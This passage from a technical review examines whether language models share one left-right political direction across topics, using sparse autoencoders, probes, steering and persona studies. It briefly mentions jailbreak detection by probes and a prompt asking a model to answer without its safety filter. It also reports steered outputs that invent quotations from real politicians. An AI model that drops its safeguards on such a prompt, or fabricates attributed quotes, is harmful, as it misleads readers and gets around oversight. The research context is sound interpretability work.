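The merged latent for left-leaning abortion texts has the length-1 decoder vector (g + a)/√2, so its value must be √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct the activation g + a. The activation's length is also √2, so no dictionary of length-1 vectors can reconstruct it with a smaller L1 penalty. Training with an L1 penalty therefore favors the merged dictionary, as does training with a tight top-k limit.

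General latents save space in the dictionary. Covering m topics takes m + 2 entries with separate latents and 2m with merged ones, so the 17 topics that Hu and colleagues studied would need 19 or 34 entries, respectively. But political SAEs often have tens of thousands of latents, which leaves plenty of room for merged ones.

The dictionary with the lowest training loss would also have one latent for each combination of lean and topic if lean had one direction on taxes and another at right angles to it on abortion. A list of topical latents therefore does not distinguish this case from a shared direction, but the decoder vectors do. If the topics share g, subtracting the vector for "right on taxes" from the one for "left on taxes" gives √2·g, and so does the same subtraction for abortion, so the two differences have a cosine similarity of 1. If the two lean directions are at right angles,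 the cosine similarity is 0.

Merging can also make a transfer test fail. A probe trained on latent values from tax texts will rely on the two tax latents. Both are inactive on abortion texts, so every abortion text gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. A probe trained on the original activations would learn g and sort the abortion texts perfectly. A researcher can avoid the problem by multiplying each of the latent probe's weights by its latent's decoder vector and adding up the results. This converts the probe into a direction in activation space, which in the example is g.

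### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a general latent in a small dictionary splits into several specific ones in a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can split into commas, full stops and question marks until no latent represents punctuation in general, even if the general category is what affects the model's behaviour. Splitting often continues as the dictionary grows, so training a larger SAE may make a general latent for lean harder to find.

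*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a less visible problem called feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate in particular cases because a more specific latent has taken over its part of the activation. A researcher could find what looks like a general left-leaning latent, see that it doesn't activate on left-leaning texts about abortion, and mistakenly conclude that the model treats abortion separately.

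Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the L1 penalty when one feature occurs only together with another. Let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The general latent reads f₁ − δf₂ from the activation and writes f₁. The specific latent reads f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁. If both features are present, the latents have values of 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

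(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is correct for every δ, but the total activity is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption. In the proof, the specific latent's decoder vector can grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, the penalty becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

The same team trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, absorption was complete, and the general feature's latent did not respond to the two together. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, that latent still responded to the two together, but with a value of 0.67 instead of 1.

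A text about abortion need not lean left, so the topic does not meet the condition for full absorption. Some phrases come closer to meeting it. If nearly every text that mentions "reproductive freedom" leans left, a latent for that phrase could absorb the general left lean. The general latent would then not activate on many left-leaning texts about abortion, while still activating on left-leaning texts about taxes.

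### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, because the right answer is indisputable. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations and compared it with the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. They scored both by F1, which is 1 only if a classifier identifies every word that starts with the letter and no others.

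No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. Results also depended on L0, the average number of latents active at once. First-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they responded but missed many words. First-letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

One latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", which the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Ablating this latent strongly reduced the model's tendency to answer S, but ablating it had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been removed from it. The model was therefore still using information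 about the first letter, but that information was in a latent labelled only as representing the word "short".

To count splits, the team used k-sparse probes, which can use only the k most useful latents. They counted a letter as split across latents if allowing one more latent raised F1 by over 0.03. They then looked for words that the ordinary probe classified correctly while all of the letter's latents were inactive. They counted such a word as absorbed if one latent had a much larger ablation effect than any other and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the ordinary probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the ordinary probe classified correctly.

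The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, and top-k training did not prevent absorption.

The measure probably underestimates absorption, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It misses cases where several latents together take over from the main latent, or where the main latent activates weakly. It also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token. However, the similarity threshold is low. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, about one random vector in nine has a cosine above 0.025 with any given direction, so the evidence for absorption comes mostly from the ablations.

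Later researchers have adapted the measure. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the version in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, as the share of a concept's cases that its main latent misses and other latents cover. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes partial absorption from full absorption, in which the main latents are essentially inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts, which are closer to political topics.

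A similar measure could be useful for studying political lean. A researcher would train a left–right probe on many topics, find the latents that track it best, and then look at abortion texts that the probe classifies correctly even though those latents are inactive. If other latents supply the missing component along the probe's direction, then abortion shares a direction with the other topics that the main latents failed to reveal. The probe would have to work on abortion without being trained on it, because a probe trained on all the topics together can succeed by adding up unrelated directions.

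Several new designs are meant to keep general latents. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries together, and the smallest must reconstruct activations by itself, which favors latents that are useful on many texts. *HiPACE* (2026) cites SAEBench results in which Matryoshka SAEs did best at moderate values of L0. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy of features into the dictionary. These designs should make a general latent more likely, though a hierarchy could still group left-leaning and right-leaning tax texts under "taxes" and have no latent for political lean.

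### The part that the dictionary does not rebuild

A shared direction may also be missing from the SAE's dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released in 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model recognised every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, according to the summary *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. A missing latent therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the concept. This example is only a partial guide to political lean, because an SAE gains little from a latent for a rarely mentioned borough, while a general lean would appear in many texts.

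Common but weak signals can also be lost because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation has a component of size c along a direction unrelated to everything else in it. A latent with value z that represents this component adds (c − z)² + λz to the loss. If c is larger than λ/2, this is lowest at z = c − λ/2. If c is smaller, it is lowest at z = 0, and the whole component stays in the error.

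Losing a direction this way may hardly affect the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance in the activations that it explains. Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1 among left texts and among right texts, and the left and right averages are 4 apart along g. A probe along g then has an AUC of 0.998. But with equal numbers of left and right texts, g accounts for only 5 of the 4,100 units of total variance, so an SAE could lose g completely and still explain 99.9% of the variance.

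Researchers have called the part of activations that an SAE leaves unexplained its "dark matter". Some of it may remain however large the dictionary, because the error seems to level off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that a linear transformation of the original activation predicts a large part of the error vector, and that the size of a small SAE's errors predicts which tokens a large SAE will reconstruct poorly. If a small dictionary has no latent for a shared opinion direction, finding none in a larger one may therefore add little evidence that none exists, since both may reconstruct the same texts poorly.

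A researcher can find out where the lean went by training three probes, on the original activations, the reconstructions and the errors.

| Where a probe can read lean | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Original and reconstruction | The SAE kept the lean, perhaps spread over many latents |
| Original and error, but not reconstruction | The SAE lost the lean |
| None of them | The search failed for a reason other than the SAE |

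A lean can be readable in both the SAE's reconstruction and its error, because an L1 penalty shrinks even the components that the SAE keeps, by λ/2 in the calculation above. Finding the lean in the error is therefore not enough to show that the SAE lost it.

In practice, the loss is often small. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained on the SAE reconstructions did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations, and the gap was larger for probes that used only a few latents. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on requests from other datasets and with new kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards). Probes on five or more latents nearly matched it on familiar kinds of request but did worse on the new ones. The team had expected them to do better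 than the linear probe on new requests, because a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

This result is consistent with a study of 113 classification tasks, also on Gemma 2 9B, that Peng and colleagues summarise. In that study, classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform those trained on the original activations. Searching the dictionary for a known concept such as political lean is therefore less sensitive than training a probe.

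Smith and colleagues could not tell why their SAEs lacked a good latent for harmful intent. The model may have the concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may have succeeded by mixing many narrower ones. The same two explanations apply if a pooled left–right probe works but no latent for general political lean turns up. Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better. If so, the comparison between probes is weaker evidence about the SAE's quality than it seems.

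The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests activated on question marks, and it turned out that only the harmless examples contained questions. Political datasets could have similar flaws, for example if left-leaning texts about abortion came from speeches and right-leaning ones from tweets.

### Random dictionaries and readable labels

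*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rebuilding activations well and having latents with clear meanings show that an SAE has found a model's real features. The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43% of the features, while the other three, including a Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7–9%.

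Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. That is mildly encouraging for a search for general lean, which ought to be more common than any single talking point. But the artificial features occurred independently of one another, so the experiment did not include the links between features that cause absorption.

The team also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping parts of each SAE random. In one version, every decoder vector stayed at its random starting value. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder vectors could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

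| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing the model's facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The latents in soft-frozen SAEs can still learn a good deal. A vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction, whereas two random vectors in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Fully frozen decoders are a cleaner comparison. They did clearly worse at rebuilding activations (0.58) and at editing facts (0.57–0.62 at most sparsity levels), but in one setting, probes on a single latent were equally accurate with frozen and trained decoders, at 0.70.

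In an SAE with tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance, so a search for a general political latent could produce false positives as well as false negatives. One safeguard is to run the same search on a frozen dictionary. If it finds equally good "general" latents there, finding one in the trained SAE is weak evidence. The search also needs a positive control, such as a direction planted in the activations.

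Clear labels for SAE latents are also weak evidence of what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, another language model could describe the resulting latents about as well as those from trained models. However, the latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

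Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that these texts do not show what would change in the model if the latent were turned off. Reading only these texts can also make a latent that responds to several topics look specific to one. Suppose a latent responds to left-leaning texts about both taxes and abortion, with an average value of 4 on taxes, 3 on abortion, and a standard deviation of 1 on each. Among 10,000 left-leaning texts on each topic, about 29 of the top 30 would be about taxes. A researcher would label the latent "left-leaning tax policy", although it is active on 99.9% of the left-leaning abortion texts. Reading random samples from each topic would avoid this mistake.

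The opposite mistake is to give a general label to a latent that only responds to certain words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these latents also became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text with no reasoning in it. Researchers should test a supposed left-leaning latent the same way, for example by inserting "working families" into a right-leaning text about taxes and checking whether the latent responds.

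### A partisan direction without a general latent

The most detailed political example is *The Amplifying Mirror*, in which Tam compared a linear probe, a difference-of-means vector and an SAE on the same 190,491 tweets, posted by sitting members of the US Congress between 2016 and 2023. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Probes trained on its activations were much more accurate.

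| Layers | Probe's AUC for the author's party |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 onwards | 0.92–0.945 |

Tam then focused on layer 18, where the signal was stable and enough layers remained for steering to affect the text. The probe's direction had an AUC of 0.945 there, and 0.935 under cross-validation on tweets held out of its training.

Her first SAEs used an L1 penalty and were hardly sparse, with over 27,000 of the 32,768 latents active on an average tweet. She switched to top-k SAEs that allow 64 active latents. At layer 18, a probe on all the latents had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the original activations. By the last layer, there was almost no difference. These SAEs therefore kept most of the information about party, so if they lack a general partisan latent, reconstruction error can't be the main reason.

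Tam examined the ten latents with the largest weights in the probe. Five had recognisable political content and responded almost only to tweets from one party. One of these responded to language about voting rights and democracy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Democrats. Another responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and its top 30 tweets were all by Republicans. The other five latents were harder to interpret, and one of them responded to heated language from both parties.

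These results could mean that the SAE divides a shared partisan direction among talking points, or that the model has only separate talking points, which the probe adds up. The Republican latent covers taxes, immigration and energy, so it is hard to call topical, though opposition to the government of the day might connect them. There could also be a general latent outside the top ten. Unless the researcher rescales the latents first, one with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the probe's score. Comparing the decoder vectors of the Republican and Democratic latents within each topic would give better evidence than their labels.

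### Does the weak average direction imply several dimensions?

At layer 18, the difference-of-means vector had an AUC of 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the trained probe. Tam infers from this gap that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, which would count against a single shared direction. But uneven variance can produce the same gap even when the parties differ along only one direction.

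In an example with two coordinates, the Republican average minus the Democratic average is (1, 1). Within each party, the first coordinate has a variance of 6, for reasons unrelated to party, and the second has a variance of 0.2. The difference-of-means vector weights both coordinates equally, so noise in the first coordinate dominates the score. A good probe divides each coordinate's difference by its within-party variance, which gives weights of 1/6 and 5.

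| Direction | Weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 0.715 |
| Best linear probe | (1/6, 5) | 0.946 |

These are almost exactly Tam's figures, in an example where party adds only one vector to the activations. Small samples probably don't explain the gap, because the averages come from so many tweets. Tam could test for uneven variance by multiplying the difference-of-means vector by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which makes the same correction in all 4,096 dimensions. If the AUC rose to about 0.94, uneven variance would be enough to explain the gap. Partisanship might still have several dimensions, but showing that would take other evidence, such as finding that separate party vectors for taxes, abortion and other topics point in clearly different directions.

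### Leans that survive ablation

Tam next steered the model along the probe's direction on 150 prompts about contested issues, including taxes and health care, using vectors 15–30% as long as the activation. Steering reversed the model's position on some prompts. After "Medicare for All would", the model described fairer health care when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. On other prompts, steering changed only the style. The model opposed repealing Obamacare in both directions, quoting a Democratic senator in one response and citing medical associations in the other. Steering also led the model to invent quotations and attribute them to real politicians and commentators.

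Steering also changed some answers outside policy. When asked where to move in the United States, the left-steered model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle, while the right-steered one suggested Tulsa and Oklahoma City. Advice about cars and home energy hardly changed. The direction's effect on more than one topic is evidence for some shared structure. But Tam describes patterns and examples instead of scoring each topic, and a sum of separate topic directions could also affect several topics.

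Ablating the direction removed the lean from only some answers. The model's description of Bernie Sanders became neutral, but its text on Medicare for All still sounded conservative and its text on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the model may have a general left lean spread through its weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, or that later layers may restore what the ablation removed.

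The two-coordinate example suggests a fourth explanation, that the direction that best detects party can be a poor one to ablate. The best probe in that example points almost entirely along the second coordinate because the first is too noisy to be useful. Ablating the probe's direction leaves about 68% of the average difference between the parties, nearly all of it in the first coordinate. Later layers could still use that difference, particularly if they can filter out the noise. Ablating the difference-of-means vector as well would show whether this explains the leans that remain.

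It is also hard to tell from one completion how much of a lean survives ablation. Tam's examples show the ablated text beside the left-steered and right-steered text, but not beside the model's ordinary answer. A prompt could still produce a conservative sentence even if the ablation had made such sentences much less frequent.

All of these results depend on labels that record the party of a tweet's author, not the tweet's position on an issue or the model's own opinion. A Republican's holiday greeting, for example, is labeled Republican. If Democrats tweet more about voting rights and Republicans more about the tax authority, a probe can also partly predict party from a tweet's subject, without using its political lean. Topical latents would then be well suited to predicting party, whether or not the model has a shared opinion direction.

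A better test for taxes and abortion would use the same SAE with different labels. A researcher would collect tweets that take a clear position on each topic, label them by that position, and balance the authors' parties as far as possible. This balancing would be difficult because few members of Congress disagree with their party on either issue. For each topic, the researcher would then take the difference between the average latent values of left-leaning and right-leaning tweets, convert it back into activation space with the decoder vectors, and test the resulting direction on the other topic's original activations.

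## Does the answer depend on the layer, the token and the prompt?

A researcher looking for a shared opinion direction has to choose which layer and tokens to record and which prompts to give the model. The search can fail because the model represents the shared lean at a different layer or token, or because the researcher recorded opinions on taxes at one layer or token and opinions on abortion at another.

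### What different layers hold

As a rough rule, early layers represent wording, middle layers represent more abstract content and late layers prepare the next token. At an early layer, a probe trained on texts about taxes may learn only that left-leaning texts use the word "inequality" and right-leaning texts use "growth", which doesn't help it classify texts about abortion. At the last layers, the activation may mostly reflect the word the model is about to write, and the left-leaning answer can be "yes" to raising taxes but "no" to banning abortion.

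The political evidence fits this rule fairly well. When Hu and colleagues plotted activations for left and right statements about the economy, the two groups almost overlapped in the early layers and separated clearly after the middle ones. Their linear probes in Llama 3 8B improved sharply from the fifth layer, and Tam's probes, trained on tweets, levelled off from about layer 14 of 32. In *Persona Perspectives*, the effects of a political persona on word meanings appeared about halfway through the model.

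The layer also matters for steering. Hu and colleagues added an economic-left vector to Llama 3 8B at layer 3, 10 or 25 and looked at the activations at layer 26. Steering at very early or very late layers either pushed the activations far outside their usual range or hardly changed them, and steering at intermediate layers worked best. If steering at a single early or late layer doesn't change the model's answers about abortion, that is weak evidence against a shared direction.

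### The same concepts at layer 8 and layer 28

Hu and colleagues divided politics into four dimensions to separate kinds of political lean that a single left–right axis mixes together. They defined a left and a right concept for each dimension.

| Dimension | Left concept | Right concept | Some of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
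| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Abortion, guns, voting rights |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

GPT-4o wrote about 10,000 statements supporting these concepts, and Hu and colleagues used linear probes, difference-of-means vectors and first principal components to extract vectors at every layer of eight models. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity between the first-component vectors for economic equality and civil authority fell from 0.85 at layer 8 to −0.17 at layer 28. They call the early similarity a "confound" because it links a left-wing concept with a right-wing one, and conclude that the later layers separate the two.

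That conclusion depends on how the team defined success. They assumed from the start that the dimensions were distinct, and they counted vectors as disentangled if similarity was high within a dimension and low across dimensions. Low similarity between the economic and civil vectors therefore counts as success whether the method removed a confound or missed a real connection. The team does accept that some early correlations, between the society and civil vectors, may reflect a more general left–right meaning.

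Shared vocabulary could also explain the change between layers. The team's keywords for GPT-4o include "regulation" under both economic equality and civil authority. If an early layer mostly represents wording, this overlap could place the two concepts close together there. The later drop in similarity might then mean that later layers represent less of the wording, not that they separate two opinions. The statements on abortion make this explanation more plausible. For a headline about an anti-abortion march, the right-leaning example praises order and "societal stability", while the left-leaning one discusses autonomy and privacy. A vector built from such statements may capture attitudes to authority as much as positions on abortion.

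A search can also fail because of the extraction method. The table shows how accurately each method classified new statements of the same kind, averaged over the four dimensions and using the best layer for each.

| Model | First component | Difference of means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
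| Gemma 1B | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

In four of the eight models, the first component was about as accurate as guessing. It mostly captures something other than lean in those models, so a low similarity between two such vectors is not evidence about political opinions. The method worked fairly well in two models, including Llama 3 8B, so the figures of 0.85 and −0.17 are more credible. But the accuracy of 0.84 comes from the best layers, and the vectors at layers 8 and 28 may have been less accurate.

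The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. The researcher decides which end is "left" by checking where the left-leaning statements fall, and if they barely separate from the right-leaning ones, the choice is almost random. A similarity of 0.85 could then just as easily have been −0.85. At layer 28, the similarity of −0.17 between equality and authority becomes +0.17 between equality and liberty, the two left concepts, because Hu and colleagues define each right vector as the opposite of the left one. A shared left–right direction would produce that positive sign. The value is also far larger than two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would normally give, although the chance level for real activations may be higher because they vary more in some directions than in others.

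Hu and colleagues' results on new data may even suggest that the dimensions share a direction. They tested the probes on statements from a political questionnaire and a media-bias quiz, first using each probe on its own dimension and then on all the new statements. If the dimensions were equally common, a probe that was always right about its own dimension and performed at chance on the other three would score 62.5% on the full set. The team writes that the probes kept high accuracy on new data, but doesn't separate the two tests. If that description covers the full set, the economic probe must have worked on other dimensions too. Its accuracy on civil statements alone would show whether it did.

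### Comparing each topic's best layer

Hu and colleagues at least compared vectors from the same layer. A common shortcut is to compare the tax vector from the layer where the tax probe works best with the abortion vector from the layer where the abortion probe works best. If the two layers differ, one shared direction can look like two.

Suppose that at each layer, the left–right difference for taxes is the same as the one for abortion. At layer 3 this shared difference is e, a vector of length 1. Later layers keep e and add 5f, where f is a vector of length 1 at right angles to e, so the difference at layer 15 is e + 5f. Let the noise in each coordinate have a standard deviation of 0.5 at layer 3 and 2 at layer 15.

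| Comparison | Cosine of the two vectors | AUC of the tax vector on abortion texts |
|---|---|---|
| Both topics at layer 3 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Both topics at layer 15 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Tax vector from layer 3, abortion at layer 15 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The best layer for each topic can also depend partly on chance. Tam's probes did almost equally well at every layer from 14 onwards, so small random variations in the data could put the peak for taxes at layer 15 and the peak for abortion at layer 28.

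A study outside politics shows how such a comparison can mislead. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. To get the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning, they built steering vectors by subtracting the average activation for responses that ignored the hint from the average for responses that mentioned it. They built one vector from each of three question sets (BBH, GPQA and MMLU) and one from all three together. For each vector, they used the layer where a probe best predicted whether the model would mention the hint.

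These are the cosine similarities for the professor hint in Gemma 3 12B.

| Vector built from | Layer | With BBH | With GPQA | With MMLU | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| GPQA | 15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| All three | 27 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The BBH vector has low similarity to the others, yet steering with it at layer 3 also made the model mention hints more often on MMLU questions. From the similarities alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model handles hints differently in BBH. Nguyen and colleagues note that the layer is confounded with the question set, so we cannot tell from the table which of them caused the low similarity. Rebuilding the BBH vector at layers 10, 15 and 27 would let us tell.

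The study also compared vectors for four kinds of hint on GPQA questions. In Gemma 3 12B, the vector for a hint about how to satisfy an automatic grader came from layer 7, and the other three came from layers 12, 15 and 41. The grader vector's similarities with the others were between −0.13 and −0.20. When the team rebuilt all four vectors at layer 24, those similarities rose to between 0.87 and 0.94. The team also changed the source of the vectors, from the model's own responses to responses written to a template. For the professor hint at layer 15, the two sources gave vectors with a similarity of 0.80, so the change of layer probably caused much of the rise. But shared wording in the templates could also have made the rebuilt vectors more alike.

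Vectors from different layers share the same coordinates because every layer adds to the same residual stream, and Nguyen and colleagues treat them as comparable for this reason. But the model can move information onto new directions between layers. It doesn't always do so. In Qwen 3.5 9B, a layer-3 vector built from all three question sets had similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with vectors from layers 9 and 16, though shared training questions may have raised them. High similarity between layers is therefore good evidence of a common direction, but low similarity is weak evidence against one. It is safer to compare taxes and abortion at the same layer, and to repeat the comparison at many layers.

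### Which token carries the lean?

A text's political lean may be readable at some tokens and not at others. In a right-leaning sentence about taxes, it might be strongest at "job creators" and weak at the final full stop. Attention can also carry this information to later tokens. Chanin and colleagues could no longer track first-letter information in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B because attention had moved it this way.

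Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose one but can dilute the signal. Suppose that left and right texts differ by 3 at only one token, with noise of standard deviation 1 at every token. A probe on that token has an AUC of 0.98. Averaging over 25 tokens with independent noise reduces the difference to 0.12 and the noise to 0.2, which lowers the AUC to 0.66. Averaging helps if most tokens carry the signal. In *Persona Perspectives*, averaging over tokens roughly halved the persona's effects compared with using the last token, but the pattern of effects was almost the same (a correlation of 0.95).

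Another option is to add words that make the model represent the lean at a single token. For classification, Hu and colleagues put the phrase "The leaning is" after each statement. Of the three prompt additions they tested on new economic statements, this one improved accuracy most. The model has to predict a word for the lean to continue the phrase, so the last token is a good place to find the lean.

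The same phrase could create a false positive in a search for shared structure. Its last token may encode the word that the model is about to write. If that word is "left" for both a tax text and an abortion text, a probe will transfer between the topics because they share a label, even if the model's own answers on them are unrelated. Asking for the lean in words specific to each topic, such as "equality" for taxes and "liberty" for abortion, could create a false negative.

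### Reading a statement, answering a question and playing a role

A statement in favour of higher taxes has a political lean of its own, but the question "Should taxes on the rich go up?" does not, so any lean in the activations must come from the answer the model is preparing. A probe trained on statements about taxes may fail on questions about abortion because the task differs, even if it would have worked on statements about abortion. When a model judges a statement, it can also represent whether the statement is acceptable, as well as whether it is right-leaning.

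*Persona Perspectives* separates these quantities better than most political studies. The team trained probes to tell acceptable from unacceptable actions on uncontroversial examples, such as lying to a supervisor about being ill. They then applied the probes to 300 first-person statements on 30 disputed topics, including abortion and labour unions, while Llama 3.1 8B played either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For stances that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the kind of probe.

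The statements were identical under both personas, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap. The conservative persona moved liberal stances the other way, so it did not simply make everything look acceptable. The model therefore seems to represent a persona's approval of many positions along a common direction. A search that only sorts texts into left and right could miss that direction, because which texts score high on it depends on the persona. However, the medians combine all the topics, and separate results for abortion and labour unions would show whether both moved.

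The persona can also determine whether two directions appear related at all. Two of the team's 33 axes of meaning are liberal–conservative and good–bad.

| Instruction to the model | How "liberal" relates to "good" |
|---|---|
| None | Close to zero |
| Answer as a liberal Democrat | Cosine of 0.39 |
| Answer as a conservative Republican | Cosine of −0.47 |

A researcher who tested the model without a persona would have concluded that the two axes were independent. Averaging the cosines for the two personas would have given −0.04 and led to the same wrong conclusion. When the team steered the model along one axis and measured its answers on another, the alignments under the active persona predicted the effects better than those under the opposite persona. A steering test on taxes and abortion should therefore use the same persona for both topics, then be repeated with at least one other persona.

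### Personas that mix left and right

Most persona studies compare a consistent liberal with a consistent conservative, which moves economic and social answers together whether or not the model connects them. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) also used personas with unusual combinations of economic and social views. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details for each persona. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B, calculated from the shares they published. A model whose answers did not depend on the propositions would score 0.50 in every cell.

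| Persona | Left answers on economic items | Libertarian answers on social items |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Libertarian right | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Changing the economic half of the persona from "left" to "right" had a substantial effect on social answers, lowering the share of libertarian answers by 0.24 for the libertarian personas and by 0.28 for the authoritarian ones. The social half had a smaller effect on economic answers, with authoritarian personas 0.05 to 0.08 further to the left. The model may associate left-wing economics with liberal social views, which would explain the larger effect. But "left" and "right" also describe social views in ordinary speech, so the effect may instead come from how the model reads the instruction. Personas that describe only a view on taxes, without political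 labels, would better test whether the model connects views on taxes and abortion.

Debevc and colleagues point out that the authoritarian-left persona usually failed to move social answers in the authoritarian direction. The other three rows show that social answers do respond to personas, and suggest that "left" and "authoritarian" had opposing effects on those answers. Someone who tested only the authoritarian-left persona might have concluded that personas do not affect social answers.

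### Languages and answer formats

Language shifted the models' positions by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but it rarely changed the order of the personas. Language alone is therefore unlikely to explain a failed search. It could still distort a comparison if the tax texts and the abortion texts came from different mixes of languages.

The answer format can distort the results more. Suppose option A is the left-wing answer to every tax question and the right-wing answer to every abortion question. A probe trained on the tax questions at the last token before the answer might learn to detect "A" and then score far below chance on abortion. To cancel such effects, Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the answer labels, or the letters or numbers attached to them, or both, and averaged the results.

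After this correction, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 0.50 on both axes under every persona. Its average position was near the centre of the compass, but its answers hardly depended on the propositions. A search for links between its economic and social answers would find nothing because the model was not really answering the questions.

A general tendency to agree can also make two topics look separate. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the test's scoring, in which agreeing moves the economic score left on half of the 18 economic items and right on the other half. Agreeing moves the social score in the same direction on 31 of the 43 social items. A prompt that makes a model more agreeable will therefore move its social score and leave its economic score almost unchanged. This may partly explain why an instruction to accept each statement "without applying a safety filter" moved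 social scores by 0.59 to 3.12 points in conversation, but economic scores by no more than 0.81.

### When the model declines to take sides

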